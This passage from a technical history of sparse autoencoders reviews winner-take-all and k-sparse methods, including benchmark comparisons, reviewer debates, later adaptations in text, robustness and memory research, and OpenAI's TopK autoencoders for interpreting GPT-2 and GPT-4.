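| Deep deconvolutional network | 0.84 |
| Convolutional deep belief network | 0.82 |
| Winner-take-all, 128 maps | 0.64 |
| Winner-take-all, two layers, 128 and 2,048 maps | 0.48 |
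| Scattering network | 0.43 |
| Convolutional kernel network | 0.39 |

In their reply to the reviewers, Makhzani and Frey wrote that they had nearly halved the best previous error for sparse unsupervised features, from 0.84 and 0.82 percent to 0.48 percent. The improvement over those two methods is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012), by Bruna and Mallat, and *Convolutional Kernel Networks* (2014), by Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues, reported slightly lower errors than 0.48 percent. The differences are five and nine test images, far too few to rank the three methods.

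When a reviewer asked how the methods compared in their number of parameters, Makhzani and Frey gave one matched comparison. With 16 maps and the same decoder architecture, a deconvolutional network had an error of 1.38 percent and their own network had 1.02 percent. That is a reasonable answer for this competing method at this size, but it doesn't show how much of the result at 0.48 percent came from having 2,048 maps in the second layer.

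These results also provide no evidence that the lifetime quota helps. The figures of 0.64 and 0.48 percent were already in the 2014 version, which used only the spatial rule. The error with 16 maps fell from 1.15 to 1.02 percent, but that is a difference of only 13 images, and other details may have changed too. Makhzani and Frey say that a moderate quota improved classification, but no results table in the main text compares the same network with and without the quota.

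### MNIST with few labels

Learning without labels should help most when labels are scarce. Makhzani and Frey trained their features on all 60,000 images but gave the SVM only some of the labels. With 300 labels, the SVM's error was 3.47 percent, compared with 4.15 percent for the kernel network, 4.70 percent for the scattering network, and 7.18 percent for what they called a supervised convolutional network. The advantage over the kernel and scattering networks shrank as labels were added. With 2,000 labels the scattering network was ahead, and with 10,000 all the methods had errors of about 0.9 percent.

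The network with an error of 7.18 percent was only partly supervised. Its lower layers were trained without labels and its top two layers with labels. Makhzani and Frey took the figure from *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition* (Ranzato, Huang and colleagues, 2007), which also reports results for the same architecture with every layer trained with labels, and with the lower layers left at their random starting values.

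| Labels | All layers supervised | Random lower layers | Unsupervised lower layers | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.63 | 8.51 | 7.18 | 3.47 |
| 1,000 | 4.48 | 4.44 | 3.21 | 1.92 |
| 2,000 | 3.05 | 3.40 | 2.53 | 1.45 |
| 5,000 | 1.98 | 2.63 | 1.52 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 60,000 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Five of the seven figures that Makhzani and Frey list for the supervised network match those in the column for unsupervised lower layers. The mistake may predate their paper. Mairal and colleagues had listed 7.18 percent under the heading "CNN" a year earlier, and Bruna and Mallat had described the convolutional network in their own comparison as learning all its filters by backpropagation.

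The correction strengthens the case against supervised training, because with 300 labels the fully supervised network of Ranzato and colleagues had an error of 10.63 percent, about three times that of the winner-take-all features. It also means that the published comparison, 7.18 percent against 3.47 percent, is between two ways of learning features without labels, eight years apart. The two networks also differ in size and in the classifier on top.

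The column for random lower layers shows that, with 300 labels, leaving those layers untrained lowered the error from 10.63 to 8.51 percent. Part of the supervised network's problem was therefore that it had too many weights to fit with 300 examples. Any method that fixes the lower layers in advance avoids this, even if those layers are random. Ranzato and colleagues also cite an error of 3 percent with 300 labels from a 2005 report by Amit and Trouvé, so 3.47 percent was not the lowest published error.

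### House numbers and photographs

SVHN has about 600,000 training images and 26,000 test images. With all the labels, Makhzani and Frey reached an accuracy of 93.1 percent using two layers of 256 and 1,024 maps. With one layer they reached 88.5 percent, so they needed the second layer to beat the 90.6 percent of a convolutional method based on k-means clustering. A supervised maxout network reached 97.5 percent, so the unsupervised features led to almost three times as many errors.

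With only 1,000 labels, the two-layer network reached 76.2 percent accuracy, against 63.9 percent for a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that learns a probability distribution over its inputs. The variational autoencoder was not convolutional, so the gap may be due as much to convolution as to winner-take-all training.

CIFAR-10 shows most clearly where the method helps. The main rival is again a form of k-means, which learns its features from image patches.

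| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| k-means, 64 maps | 62.3 |
| Winner-take-all, 64 maps | 68.9 |
| k-means, 256 maps | 70.2 |
| Winner-take-all, 256 maps | 72.3 |
| k-means, 4,000 maps | 79.6 |
| Winner-take-all, three layers, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 maps | 80.1 |
| k-means, three layers, 1,600, 3,200 and 3,200 maps | 82.0 |
| NOMP, three layers, 3,200, 6,400 and 6,400 maps | 82.9 |
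| Supervised maxout network | 88.3 |

The lead over k-means is 6.6 percentage points with 64 maps and 2.1 points with 256. In the 2014 version, Makhzani and Frey found almost no difference with 512 maps. They reasoned that patch-based methods use many features on shifted copies of one pattern, which matters much more with few features than with thousands. The results fit this explanation well. With 4,000 maps, a single layer of k-means could therefore get nearly the same accuracy as three layers of winner-take-all training.

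NOMP, the best unsupervised rival, is a non-negative version of orthogonal matching pursuit, from a family of encoders that Makhzani had rejected as too slow when defending the k-sparse autoencoder. NOMP's result is an average over seven models, while Makhzani and Frey used a single model without fine-tuning or data augmentation. NOMP's 2.8-point lead might be smaller under equal conditions.

Depth helped less than it does in supervised networks. In 2014, Makhzani and Frey reported that one layer of their features, with more than 32 maps, was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as a supervised network with the same single-layer architecture. The large gap to the best supervised networks therefore came from the deeper layers. Each deeper layer needed many more maps than the one below, and they suggested that this was because it has to represent combinations of parts without any information about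 which combinations matter. Their largest network at the time had 512 maps in its first layer and 4,096 in its second, and each layer took only about six hours to train on one graphics processor.

The 2014 version also tested the method on NORB, a data set of toy photographs. A two-layer model had an error of 4.7 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the k-sparse autoencoder with fixed features, but k-means with 4,000 maps had already reached 2.7 percent. The 2015 paper drops NORB from its results and adds SVHN. Its abstract also lists ImageNet and the Toronto Face Dataset among the data sets on which the method learns features and classifies competitively, but for these two the main text shows learned filters and no classification results.

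### Fine-tuning

In all these experiments, the features stayed fixed after the autoencoder was trained. Two reviewers asked what would happen if the weights were then fine-tuned with the labels, and how the result would compare with training the same network from random weights.

Makhzani and Frey replied that fine-tuning improved their results slightly when labels were scarce. With plentiful labels, the fine-tuned network was only marginally better than a randomly initialised one trained with dropout, although it reached that accuracy much faster. They concluded that the method was mainly useful when labels were limited. This agrees with their earlier results for the k-sparse autoencoder, whose advantage over dropout disappeared after fine-tuning. They promised to discuss fine-tuning fully in the final paper, but in its main text they say only that they did not fine-tune the filters in any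 experiment.

### How new the method was

The published reviews were mostly favourable but divided about novelty. One reviewer, who had worked on autoencoders, really liked the paper. Another called the ideas "not revolutionary" but sound, and a third listed only one weakness, that the paper added one more method for training autoencoders. Another reviewer, whose comments survive only in quotations by Makhzani and Frey, thought the novelty was limited because many papers had used sparsity in similar settings.

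Makhzani and Frey answered that their sparsity constraint was quite different from earlier ones and performed better. They also pointed to how the network learned. A deconvolutional network uses an iterative optimisation to find the feature maps for an image. A related method, convolutional predictive sparse decomposition, trains a separate encoder to predict the result. A winner-take-all autoencoder trains its encoder and decoder together by ordinary backpropagation.

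The reply does not mention the closest precedent, the same 2007 paper that supplied the mislabelled figures. Ranzato and colleagues also applied each filter at every position. Before decoding, they recorded the position of the largest value in each feature map and set all the other values to zero. They tested this on small images of two crossing bars in random places. Four filters learned the four possible orientations of a bar, while an ordinary autoencoder with four hidden units learned nothing resembling a bar.

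They also had a form of lifetime sparsity. They put a function between the encoder and decoder with an adaptive threshold that rises when a unit has been active recently, so a unit can produce a large output only after a long enough quiet period. This limits how often each unit is active over the training set, much as Rumelhart and Zipser's moving thresholds did, but gradually and without an exact quota.

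Ranzato and colleagues trained their model differently. For each input, they first used gradient descent to find a code that reconstructed the input well and stayed close to the encoder's prediction. They then adjusted the decoder to reconstruct the input from that code, and the encoder to predict the code. Makhzani and Frey removed the search, so their claim to a faster and simpler method also holds in comparison with this paper. The idea of one winner per feature map, however, was already eight years old.

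Romero and colleagues had already used exact quotas in work published in February 2014, which the winner-take-all paper does not cite. Their method counts each unit's wins over a full pass through the training data, so the quota applies to the whole data set and a unit can win often in one batch and rarely in another. The winner-take-all quota applies to each batch separately, which makes it simpler because it needs only a sort, but ties it to the batch size. Makhzani and Frey also let a unit keep the values of its winning activations and allowed many units to be active on one input, whereas Romero and colleagues trained toward a target with a single active unit.

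## k-sparse layers in text and vision from 2016 to 2023

Makhzani and Frey judged their features mainly by how well a classifier could use them. Between 2016 and 2023, other researchers borrowed parts of the k-sparse and winner-take-all designs to get units that a person could understand, or networks that tolerated noise or retained what they had learned. They rarely adopted a whole design, and usually kept the competition between units while changing either how winners were chosen or how dead units were handled.

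### Readable word vectors

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used sets, have 300 numbers, or dimensions, per word, and a single dimension rarely means anything by itself. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) wanted dimensions that a person could name. They trained an autoencoder with 1,000 units on the embeddings of 15,000 common words and used its activations as new word vectors. Like today's sparse autoencoders for language models, it took as input representations that another model had already learned.

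Subramanian and colleagues describe SPINE as a variant of the k-sparse autoencoder, but it has no top-k step. They take the term from lecture notes by Andrew Ng, which use the older penalty on average activation. Makhzani and Frey had pointed out that this penalty doesn't make the code for any particular input sparse. SPINE keeps a penalty of this kind and tries to fix that weakness. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) incorrectly describes SPINE as using Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoders.

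SPINE's activations lie between 0 and 1, because a capped ReLU turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. The training loss adds up three terms:

- Reconstruction loss: the average of ||x − x̂||² over the words, where the encoder sees a version of x with random noise added.
- Average sparsity loss: Σ_h max(0, ρ_h − ρ\*)², where ρ_h is the average activation of unit h over all the words and ρ\* is a target, set to 0.15.
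- Partial sparsity loss: the average over the words of Σ_h z_h(1 − z_h).

The second term penalises a unit whose average activation is above the target. If the target is 0.5 and there are four words, a unit could meet it with an activation of 0.5 on every word, which isn't sparse. The third term would add a penalty of 0.25 for each of those words, but nothing for activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which have the same average. Together, the two terms push each unit to be fully active on a minority of words and inactive on the rest.

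If every activation were 0 or 1, a target of 0.15 would allow an average of up to 150 active units per word. This is a form of lifetime sparsity, and it doesn't limit how many units are active for any single word. The second term doesn't penalize units below the target, so unlike the older KL penalty, it does nothing to revive a dead unit.

The partial sparsity loss made GloVe vectors 22 percent sparser and word2vec vectors 67 percent sparser at similar reconstruction error. Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, which gave less coherent dimensions by an automatic measure. They pointed out that the L1 penalty is the same whether one unit responds to every word or two units divide the words between them.

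Their main evidence is a word intrusion test. For each dimension, they took the four words with the highest activations and added an intruder, a word that ranked in the bottom half of that dimension but near the top of another. Three crowdworkers tried to pick out the intruder, and the majority answer counted. For the sparse methods, the test covered 300 randomly chosen dimensions per set of vectors.

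| Vectors | Intruders found, from GloVe (percent) | Intruders found, from word2vec (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 22.97 | 26.08 |
| Sparse coding with an L1 penalty | 28.18 | 41.75 |
| SPINE | 68.35 | 74.83 |

Guessing would find 20 percent of the intruders, so the original dimensions were close to meaningless by this test. SPINE's advantage is more than ten times the sampling error. Its lead over sparse coding may be partly due to tuning, because Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings with an automatic coherence measure that correlates with human judgement, but ran sparse coding with its inventors' recommended settings. The test also covers only the four strongest words in each dimension, while a unit at the target rate could be fully active on more than 2,000 words.

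Some dimensions separated different senses of a word. For "remote", one of the strongest dimensions in the word2vec version contained "villages" and "huts", and another contained "button" and "keyboard".

The abstract also claims better performance on other language tasks, but the evidence for this is mixed. SPINE beat the original vectors on six of seven tasks with GloVe but only three of seven with word2vec, and did worse at judging word similarity with both. Using 2,000 or more units made the dimensions more interpretable but severely hurt performance on the tasks.

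Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, also wanted interpretable dimensions, and they did use the 2013 selection rule. They put a k-sparse layer between the encoder and decoder of a network trained to reproduce its input sentence. They scored each unit by how similar in meaning its ten most strongly activating sentences were.

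On lines from films, the average coherence score (higher is better) improved from −2.01 at k = 100 to −1.76 at k = 15. An ordinary autoencoder with no sparsity scored −1.85, better than the network with k = 100. Trifonov and colleagues expected training with sparsity to work better than fitting a sparse dictionary to a finished network's sentence vectors. The film results at k = 15 support this, since the fitted dictionary scored −1.88, but the two methods tied on image captions.

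The sparse network also lost detail, for example by turning "two cars" into "two buses". With k = 15, it did worse than the ordinary autoencoder on eight of eleven language tasks, but better on the two that involved the sentiment of film lines.

### Letting the losers learn

*KATE* (Chen and Zaki, 2017) found that autoencoders trained on whole documents learned nearly the same feature in many units. The inputs were word counts, which a few common words dominate. In a 20-unit autoencoder trained on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, the word stems "line", "subject" and "organ" had the strongest connections to every unit. These stems probably come from the posts' headers. A k-sparse autoencoder with k = 6 reduced this repetition, but the same stems still had the strongest connections to six of its units.

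Like the k-sparse autoencoder, KATE has tied weights and makes units compete within each input. It uses tanh activations, which lie between −1 and 1, and its positive and negative units compete separately. Half of the k winners are the largest positive activations and half are the most negative. On each side, KATE adds up the losers' activations, multiplies the sum by a constant α, adds the result to every winner, and then sets the losers to zero.

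Chen and Zaki give an example with k = 2 and activations of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. The winners are 0.8 and −0.6. The losing positive activations sum to 0.3 and the losing negative ones to −0.4, so the winners become 0.8 + 0.3α and −0.6 − 0.4α. With α = 6.26, the value in their main experiments, these are about 2.68 and −3.10, and most of each winner's final activation comes from the losers.

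This transfer also prevents dead units. Because the losers' activations contribute to the winners' values, the error signal passes back through the winners to the losers. This is somewhat like Rumelhart and Zipser's leaky learning. However, all the losers on one side receive the same signal, apart from scaling by the slope of tanh, so it doesn't train them to specialise in different things. With α = 0, no signal reaches the losers, and Chen and Zaki regard the result as an ordinary k-sparse autoencoder.

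After training, KATE drops the competition and uses every unit's tanh activation, so its features are not sparse. Competition serves only to make the units different from one another. Chen and Zaki measured the overlap between units' weights on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). With 20 units, the plain autoencoder scored 0.976, the k-sparse autoencoder 0.268 and KATE 0.097.

The features also helped a classifier assign posts to their newsgroups. With 128 units, accuracy was 74.4 percent for KATE and 48.6 percent for the k-sparse autoencoder. With 512 units, the figures were 76.1 and 67.5 percent.

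The amplified transfer explains only a small part of this lead. With 128 units and α = 2/k, which passes on the losers' total without amplifying it, KATE still reached 71.1 percent. Replacing tanh with a sigmoid, which has no negative values and so no negative winners, reduced accuracy to 56.8 percent. Having both positive and negative activations therefore seems to matter more than the amplification.

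KATE's advantage also varied with the data. The k-sparse autoencoder was slightly better at labelling Wikipedia articles, and with 512 units the two models were almost equal on Reuters news stories. KATE took about two and a half times as long to train on 20 Newsgroups. Chen and Zaki wanted meaningful topics and showed lists of words such as "god", "christian" and "bibl" for individual units, but they did not test whether human judges could interpret them.

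### Sparse layers that tolerate noise

In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) moved top-k selection from autoencoders into ordinary classifiers. They worked at Numenta, a company that develops algorithms modelled on the neocortex, and their aim was robustness to noise, not interpretable units. Their k-winners layer replaces ReLU, has no decoder and learns from labels.

Ahmad and Scheinkman argue that sparse patterns rarely resemble one another by accident. Suppose a stored pattern has 24 active units and an input matches it if at least 12 of them are active, so that an input can lose half of the pattern and still match. By their formula, a random pattern of 24 active units matches about once in 800 tries if the layer has 100 units, but only about three times in 10¹⁵ if it has 1,000. A random input that activates half of all units matches more than half of the time, however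 large the layer is.

This calculation assumes that every unit is equally likely to be active. If a few units win most of the time, unrelated inputs overlap more. Ahmad and Scheinkman therefore added boosting, which favours units that have won rarely. For each unit i, the layer keeps a running average d_i of how often it has won, and multiplies its activation by

b_i = exp(β(k/N − d_i)),

where N is the number of units and β sets the strength of the boost. The k largest products determine the winners, but the layer passes on the winners' original activations. As in the 2013 design, more units stay active after training, in this case 50 percent more.

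One of their layers had 700 units and k = 100. With β = 1.5, boosting multiplies a unit's activation by 1.24 for the ranking if the unit never wins, and by 0.59 if it wins on half of the inputs. Boosting therefore does more to hold back frequent winners than to help dead units. If a dead unit's activation is negative, boosting lowers its rank. The largest possible boost is exp(βk/N), which approaches 1 as the layer becomes sparser. The moving thresholds of Rumelhart and Zipser had no such limit, since they kept shifting until the unit won.

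Ahmad and Scheinkman tested robustness by making as many as half of the pixels in MNIST images nearly white. They counted correct answers over 11 noise levels, including zero noise. Their networks had one or two convolutional layers followed by a hidden layer, and the sparse versions also left out most of the hidden layer's incoming weights.

| Network | Accuracy without noise (percent) | Accuracy over all noise levels (percent) |
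|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 99.14 | 67.8 |
| Dense, two convolutional layers | 99.31 | 88.2 |
| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 98.41 | 91.2 |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 99.09 | 94.3 |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers, but a dense hidden layer | 98.89 | 93.0 |
| The same, with 70 percent of the hidden layer's weights removed | 98.92 | 64.2 |

The sparse networks were slightly less accurate than the dense ones on clean images but much more accurate on noisy ones. In the last row, removing weights without also limiting the hidden layer's activations made the network worse than any fully dense one, an exception to Ahmad and Scheinkman's conclusion that sparsity at any level helps. On noisy recordings of spoken words, the sparse network gave about 29 percent more correct answers than the best dense network.

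Ahmad and Scheinkman calculated that sparsity should cut the multiplications between some layers by a factor of 10 or more. But the software of the time couldn't take advantage of this, so the sparse networks ran no faster.

In a Numenta forum thread named after the paper, a reader noticed that the larger sparse network had 64 filters in its second layer, while the dense one had only 30. This weakens the comparison, although the sparse network with one convolutional layer also beat both dense networks on noisy inputs. The same reader described boosting as a new way to enforce lifetime sparsity, and pointed out that nobody had shown it to be better than the quota in the winner-take-all autoencoder. That criticism seems right, since the paper does not compare the two.

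Another reader built a small network with k-winners but without the other features. With half of the pixels corrupted, its accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 37 percent for a plain network and 21 percent for one with dropout. On clean images it scored 94.4 percent and the plain network 98.4 percent, so here the robustness came with a larger loss of accuracy on clean images.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports a similar benefit in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Keeping only the top k activations in certain layers made the networks less sensitive to noisy inputs and wrong training labels, and made their confidence estimates more accurate.

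### Sparse codes for memory

*AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (Kowadlo, Ahmed and Rawlinson, 2019) uses k-sparse layers in a model of the hippocampus, a brain region that can store an experience after a single exposure. The system first extracts visual features with a convolutional autoencoder that combines the 2013 and 2015 designs.

The Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm keeps the k most active filters at each position in the image, so the same filter can be kept at many positions. Makhzani and Frey had instead kept only one position for each filter.

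One filter could even win at most of the positions, so a second rule ensures that every filter trains on at least one image in each batch. The autoencoder had 121 filters and trained with k = 1 on batches of 128 images. The 2015 quota fixed the share of inputs on which a filter could stay active, but this rule sets only a minimum, so a filter for a common stroke can be active often and a filter for a rare stroke still gets some training.

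A later part of the system uses top-k selection to keep memories apart. It has 225 units with fixed random weights, and ten of them win for each input. A unit that has just won is temporarily inhibited, so the next image tends to activate different units even if it looks similar. In the experiments, the system had to store 20 images at a time. This takes 200 units if no two images share one, so 225 are just enough.

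Kowadlo and colleagues tested the system on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The system received one example of each of 20 characters and had to match them to versions written by another person. The autoencoder's features alone gave 71.6 percent accuracy, and the full system reached 86.4 percent without labels. A simple convolutional network had scored 86.5 percent and people 95.5 percent. These results show the value of adding the memory system, but not how much either of the autoencoder's selection rules contributed. Interpretability was not a goal of the work.

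*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) used top-k selection to stop a classifier from forgetting old classes as it learned new ones. If each image activates only a few units, learning a new class should leave most units unchanged. Dead units make forgetting more likely because the remaining units have to be reused for each new class. Much like Makhzani and Frey, Bricken and colleagues therefore started with every unit active and lowered k linearly, but they justified this by citing a switch from excitation to inhibition in the developing brain.

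Bricken and colleagues also subtracted the largest losing activation from every winner, which Makhzani and Frey had not done. With k = 2, activations of 5, 4 and 3 become 2, 1 and 0. Bricken and colleagues found that this subtraction considerably reduced forgetting. They trained networks with 10,000 units on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time. Afterwards, the top-k network with k = 10 correctly classified 71 percent of images from all ten classes, compared with 21 percent for a ReLU network. Adding a method that protects important weights raised the top-k network's accuracy to 86 percent.

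Bricken and colleagues also found that the optimiser can cause dead units, regardless of how the winners are chosen. Many optimisers, including Adam, update weights using a running average of past gradients. When a unit stops winning, its gradient becomes zero, but the old average keeps moving its weights for a while and can push them to where the unit never wins again. They avoided this by using plain gradient descent, which has no running average.

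## TopK sparse autoencoders for language models

The GPT-4 autoencoder that Gao and colleagues described in June 2024 had about 4,000 times as many units as the largest one in Makhzani and Frey's 2013 k-sparse paper. Gao and colleagues cite that paper for the design. They trained their autoencoder on 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

Gabriel Goh, one of the OpenAI researchers, suggested the TopK activation. Before the team started its large training runs, TopK had reportedly beaten every alternative consistently in extensive small-scale tests. By then the researchers had also worked out how to scale all the relevant settings.

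The inputs come from the residual stream, which holds a vector for each token. Every layer of a language model reads this vector and adds to it. In GPT-2 Small, a public model from 2019, the vector has 768 entries, and the researchers took it from layer 8 of 12. For GPT-4, they used a layer five-sixths of the way through. They wanted a late layer, which should contain many features, but not one so late that it specialises in predicting the next token.

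### What changed from the 2013 design

The TopK autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre,

and the main training loss is ||x − x̂||². The offset b_pre starts at a typical input, so the encoder works with differences from that point, and the decoder adds the offset back.

| | k-sparse autoencoder, 2013 | TopK autoencoder, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One matrix for encoder and decoder | Two matrices, which start as transposes of each other |
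| Units | 1,000 or 4,000 | Up to 16 million |
| Units per input dimension | 1.3 or 2 | 43 for GPT-2 Small with 32,768 units |
| Schedule for k | Falls during training | None |
| Other remedies for dead units | None | Transpose initialisation and an auxiliary loss |
| Active units after training | αk | k |

Gao and colleagues give each unit separate encoder weights, which can diverge from the unit's atom during training. This should help when atoms overlap, because the encoder weights can rotate away from other atoms that often appear in the same input.

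At the start of training, each unit's encoder weights point in the same direction as its atom, so the unit responds most strongly to inputs that its atom can help reconstruct. In tests on GPT-2 Small, this initialisation substantially lowered the reconstruction error. Anthropic researchers independently developed the same strategy at about the same time.

Some other details made little difference. The researchers' code applies a ReLU after selection, but the training curves looked the same without it, because the k largest activations are almost always positive. Even the activation ranked just below the cut-off is usually well above zero. Giving each unit its own offset, as Makhzani and Frey did, made training slightly faster but didn't change the final error.

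The researchers also rescale every atom to length 1 after each training step. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty needs a rule like this because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by halving the activations and doubling the length of the atoms. TopK has no such penalty, but rescaling still reduced the error slightly.

### Training dead units on the remaining error

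Gao and colleagues ran into the dead units that a reviewer of the k-sparse paper had predicted for larger dictionaries. When they used about 2 million units on GPT-2 Small (some 2,700 per input dimension) with k = 32 and took no preventive measures, up to 90 percent of the units died. They counted a unit as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens, about 76 of their usual batches.

Besides the transpose initialisation, their remedy was an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It gives dead units the task of reconstructing whatever the active units have missed:

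1. Reconstruct the input as usual and compute the remaining error, e = x − x̂.
2. Among the dead units only, keep the largest activations, typically 512 of them, and set the others to zero.
3. Multiply these activations by their atoms and add up the results to get ê, an estimate of the error.
4. Compute ||e − ê||², multiply it by a small weight, typically 1/32, and add it to the main loss.

Suppose the active units leave an error of (0, 5). A dead unit has the atom (0.8, 0.6) and an activation of 1, so ê is (0.8, 0.6) and the difference e − ê is (−0.8, 4.4). Gradient descent moves the atom along this difference. Adding one tenth of the difference to the atom gives (0.72, 1.04), or (0.57, 0.82) after rescaling to length 1, which is closer to the direction of the error. The auxiliary loss also increases the unit's activation on this input, so the unit is more likely to reach the top k next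 time.

AuxK trains dead units to reconstruct the part of the input that the active units miss. Rumelhart and Zipser's leaky learning also trained the losing units, but it moved them toward the whole input, which the winners may already represent well. AuxK adds only about 10 percent to the computation, because the encoder has already calculated the dead units' activations.

With AuxK, the transpose initialisation or both, the number of dead units rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. At the end of training, 7 percent of the GPT-4 autoencoder's 16 million units were dead, or more than a million. For comparison, the researchers cite an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million units, of which only 12 million were alive.

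The ReLU autoencoders trained for comparison had about as few dead units, or fewer, so these results don't show that TopK itself is good at keeping units alive. On GPT-2 Small, the ReLU autoencoders relied on another remedy, which was to reset dead units periodically during training.

### Shrinkage and the refinement test

Gao and colleagues claim that TopK has four advantages over a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty: it avoids shrinkage, sets L0 directly, reconstructs better at equal sparsity, and removes spurious weak activations.

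To measure shrinkage, they encoded inputs with a trained autoencoder and recorded which units were active. They then kept those units and the decoder fixed, and searched for the non-negative activations that gave the lowest squared error. If the encoder's activations are systematically too small, this search should increase them. In the earlier example with orthogonal atoms, it would raise the L1 activations of 4 and 1 back to 5 and 2.

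On GPT-2 Small, refinement increased the activations of ReLU autoencoders on average. For TopK autoencoders the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction. This is good evidence that TopK avoids shrinkage.

Refinement is close to the inversion step that Makhzani and Frey dropped from iterative thresholding. It noticeably improved the reconstructions of both kinds of autoencoder, so the values that a TopK encoder computes in one pass, though unbiased, are not optimal. TopK kept part of its lead after refinement, so shrinkage explains only some of the difference. The rest must come from a better dictionary or a better choice of units.

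### Setting L0 directly

Gao and colleagues tried five values of the penalty weight λ and four learning rates for their ReLU baseline. They still had to interpolate between runs to compare methods at exactly 128 active units. One of the other baselines never had more than 25 active units, even with small penalties.

TopK is more convenient, but someone still has to choose k, and the researchers acknowledged that they did not know which value made the units most interpretable.

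In their tests on GPT-2 Small, the best k depended on the measure. Simple patterns of tokens explained the units better when k was small. A larger k, up to a point, made each unit's effects more specific and made it easier to find a single unit that tracked a known feature, such as the language of a text. Removing one unit changed the model's predictions for the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of possible tokens, compared with 60 percent for removing one entry of the residual stream.

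These trends broke down at k = 512, which is close to the input's 768 dimensions. Many units were then active on a large share of tokens, and these units were noticeably harder to interpret. An autoencoder with so many active units can reconstruct its inputs well by learning the directions of greatest variance, much as principal component analysis does.

### Reconstruction at equal sparsity

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU and two newer designs meant to avoid shrinkage, Gated and ProLU autoencoders. A Gated autoencoder computes which units are active separately from how strongly they activate. ProLU applies a learned threshold, as JumpReLU does.

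With 32,768 units on GPT-2 Small, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated. At 128 active units, the difference in error between TopK and ReLU grew with the total number of units, in TopK's favor.

The researchers also replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. On this test, with 131,072 units, TopK beat all the other designs, including Gated. At equal squared error, TopK reconstructions still harmed the predictions less. TopK and Gated had about the same squared error, so the conclusion that TopK performed best overall depends on the prediction test. Similar runs on GPT-4 gave consistent results, although the researchers were less confident in them.

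TopK also generally isolated known features better than ReLU did. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising a language or a person's occupation, the researchers looked for the single unit that best predicted the answer. They tuned the baselines with some care, but they were testing their own preferred design, so comparisons by other groups are better evidence.

### Weak activations and simple explanations

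A ReLU unit can be slightly active on text that has little to do with its main feature. TopK usually sets these weak activations to zero because they are not among the k largest. Gao and colleagues argued that this makes a unit's activations easier to explain.

A good explanation needs both recall and precision. Recall is the share of a unit's activations that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of the explanation's matches on which the unit is active. The researchers describe a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "responds to stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, because it also covers every other use of the word.

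To test many units with little compute, they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a program that describes a unit by short token patterns. N2G takes passages on which the unit is active and finds the shortest ending of each that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced without deactivating the unit, and treats their positions as wildcards. The program builds the explanation from up to 16 activations and measures recall on 16 others.

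Explanations of TopK units had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU units and slightly lower precision, at over 0.9 times the ReLU figure. The TopK explanations were better on a score that combines recall and precision. The autoencoders had the same number of units and similar L0.

This supports the claim that TopK units follow simple patterns more closely, but it doesn't show that the missing activations were spurious. A weak activation may follow a rule that is too complicated for N2G. In the GPT-2 autoencoders, the two most frequently active units track a token's position in the text, and TopK was probably cutting off some of their weaker activations, which would have carried real information about position.

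N2G also explains only a small part of what the autoencoder does. Gao and colleagues replaced every unit's activation with the value its explanation predicted, and ran GPT-2 on the result. In the best case, GPT-2 did better than a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, but they acknowledge that most of the autoencoder's reconstruction remained unexplained.

### Scaling up to GPT-4

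Exact sparsity also saves computation. With a few dozen active units out of millions, the decoder processes only those units' atoms, and the gradients involve only the same subset. The encoder still has to compute every activation to rank them. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the unnecessary multiplications, which in theory makes training up to six times as efficient. For the largest autoencoder, they split the units into 512 parts and compared the top candidates from each part to find the overall top k.

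They also fitted a formula for the error of GPT-4 autoencoders with n units and k active units, trained until the error stopped improving:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

Always predicting the average activation gives an error of 1. At k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.51 with 16,384 units and 0.42 with 131,072. At k = 128, the corresponding errors are 0.43 and 0.34. If the formula continues to hold, adding units can't reduce the error below about 0.20 at k = 32 or 0.18 at k = 128, because the last term doesn't depend on n.

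The researchers had not expected such a floor, since a large enough autoencoder could in principle reconstruct anything. They suspect that part of each activation vector has little or no structure to learn. Their tests on random vectors support this explanation, because adding units reduced the error much more slowly there.

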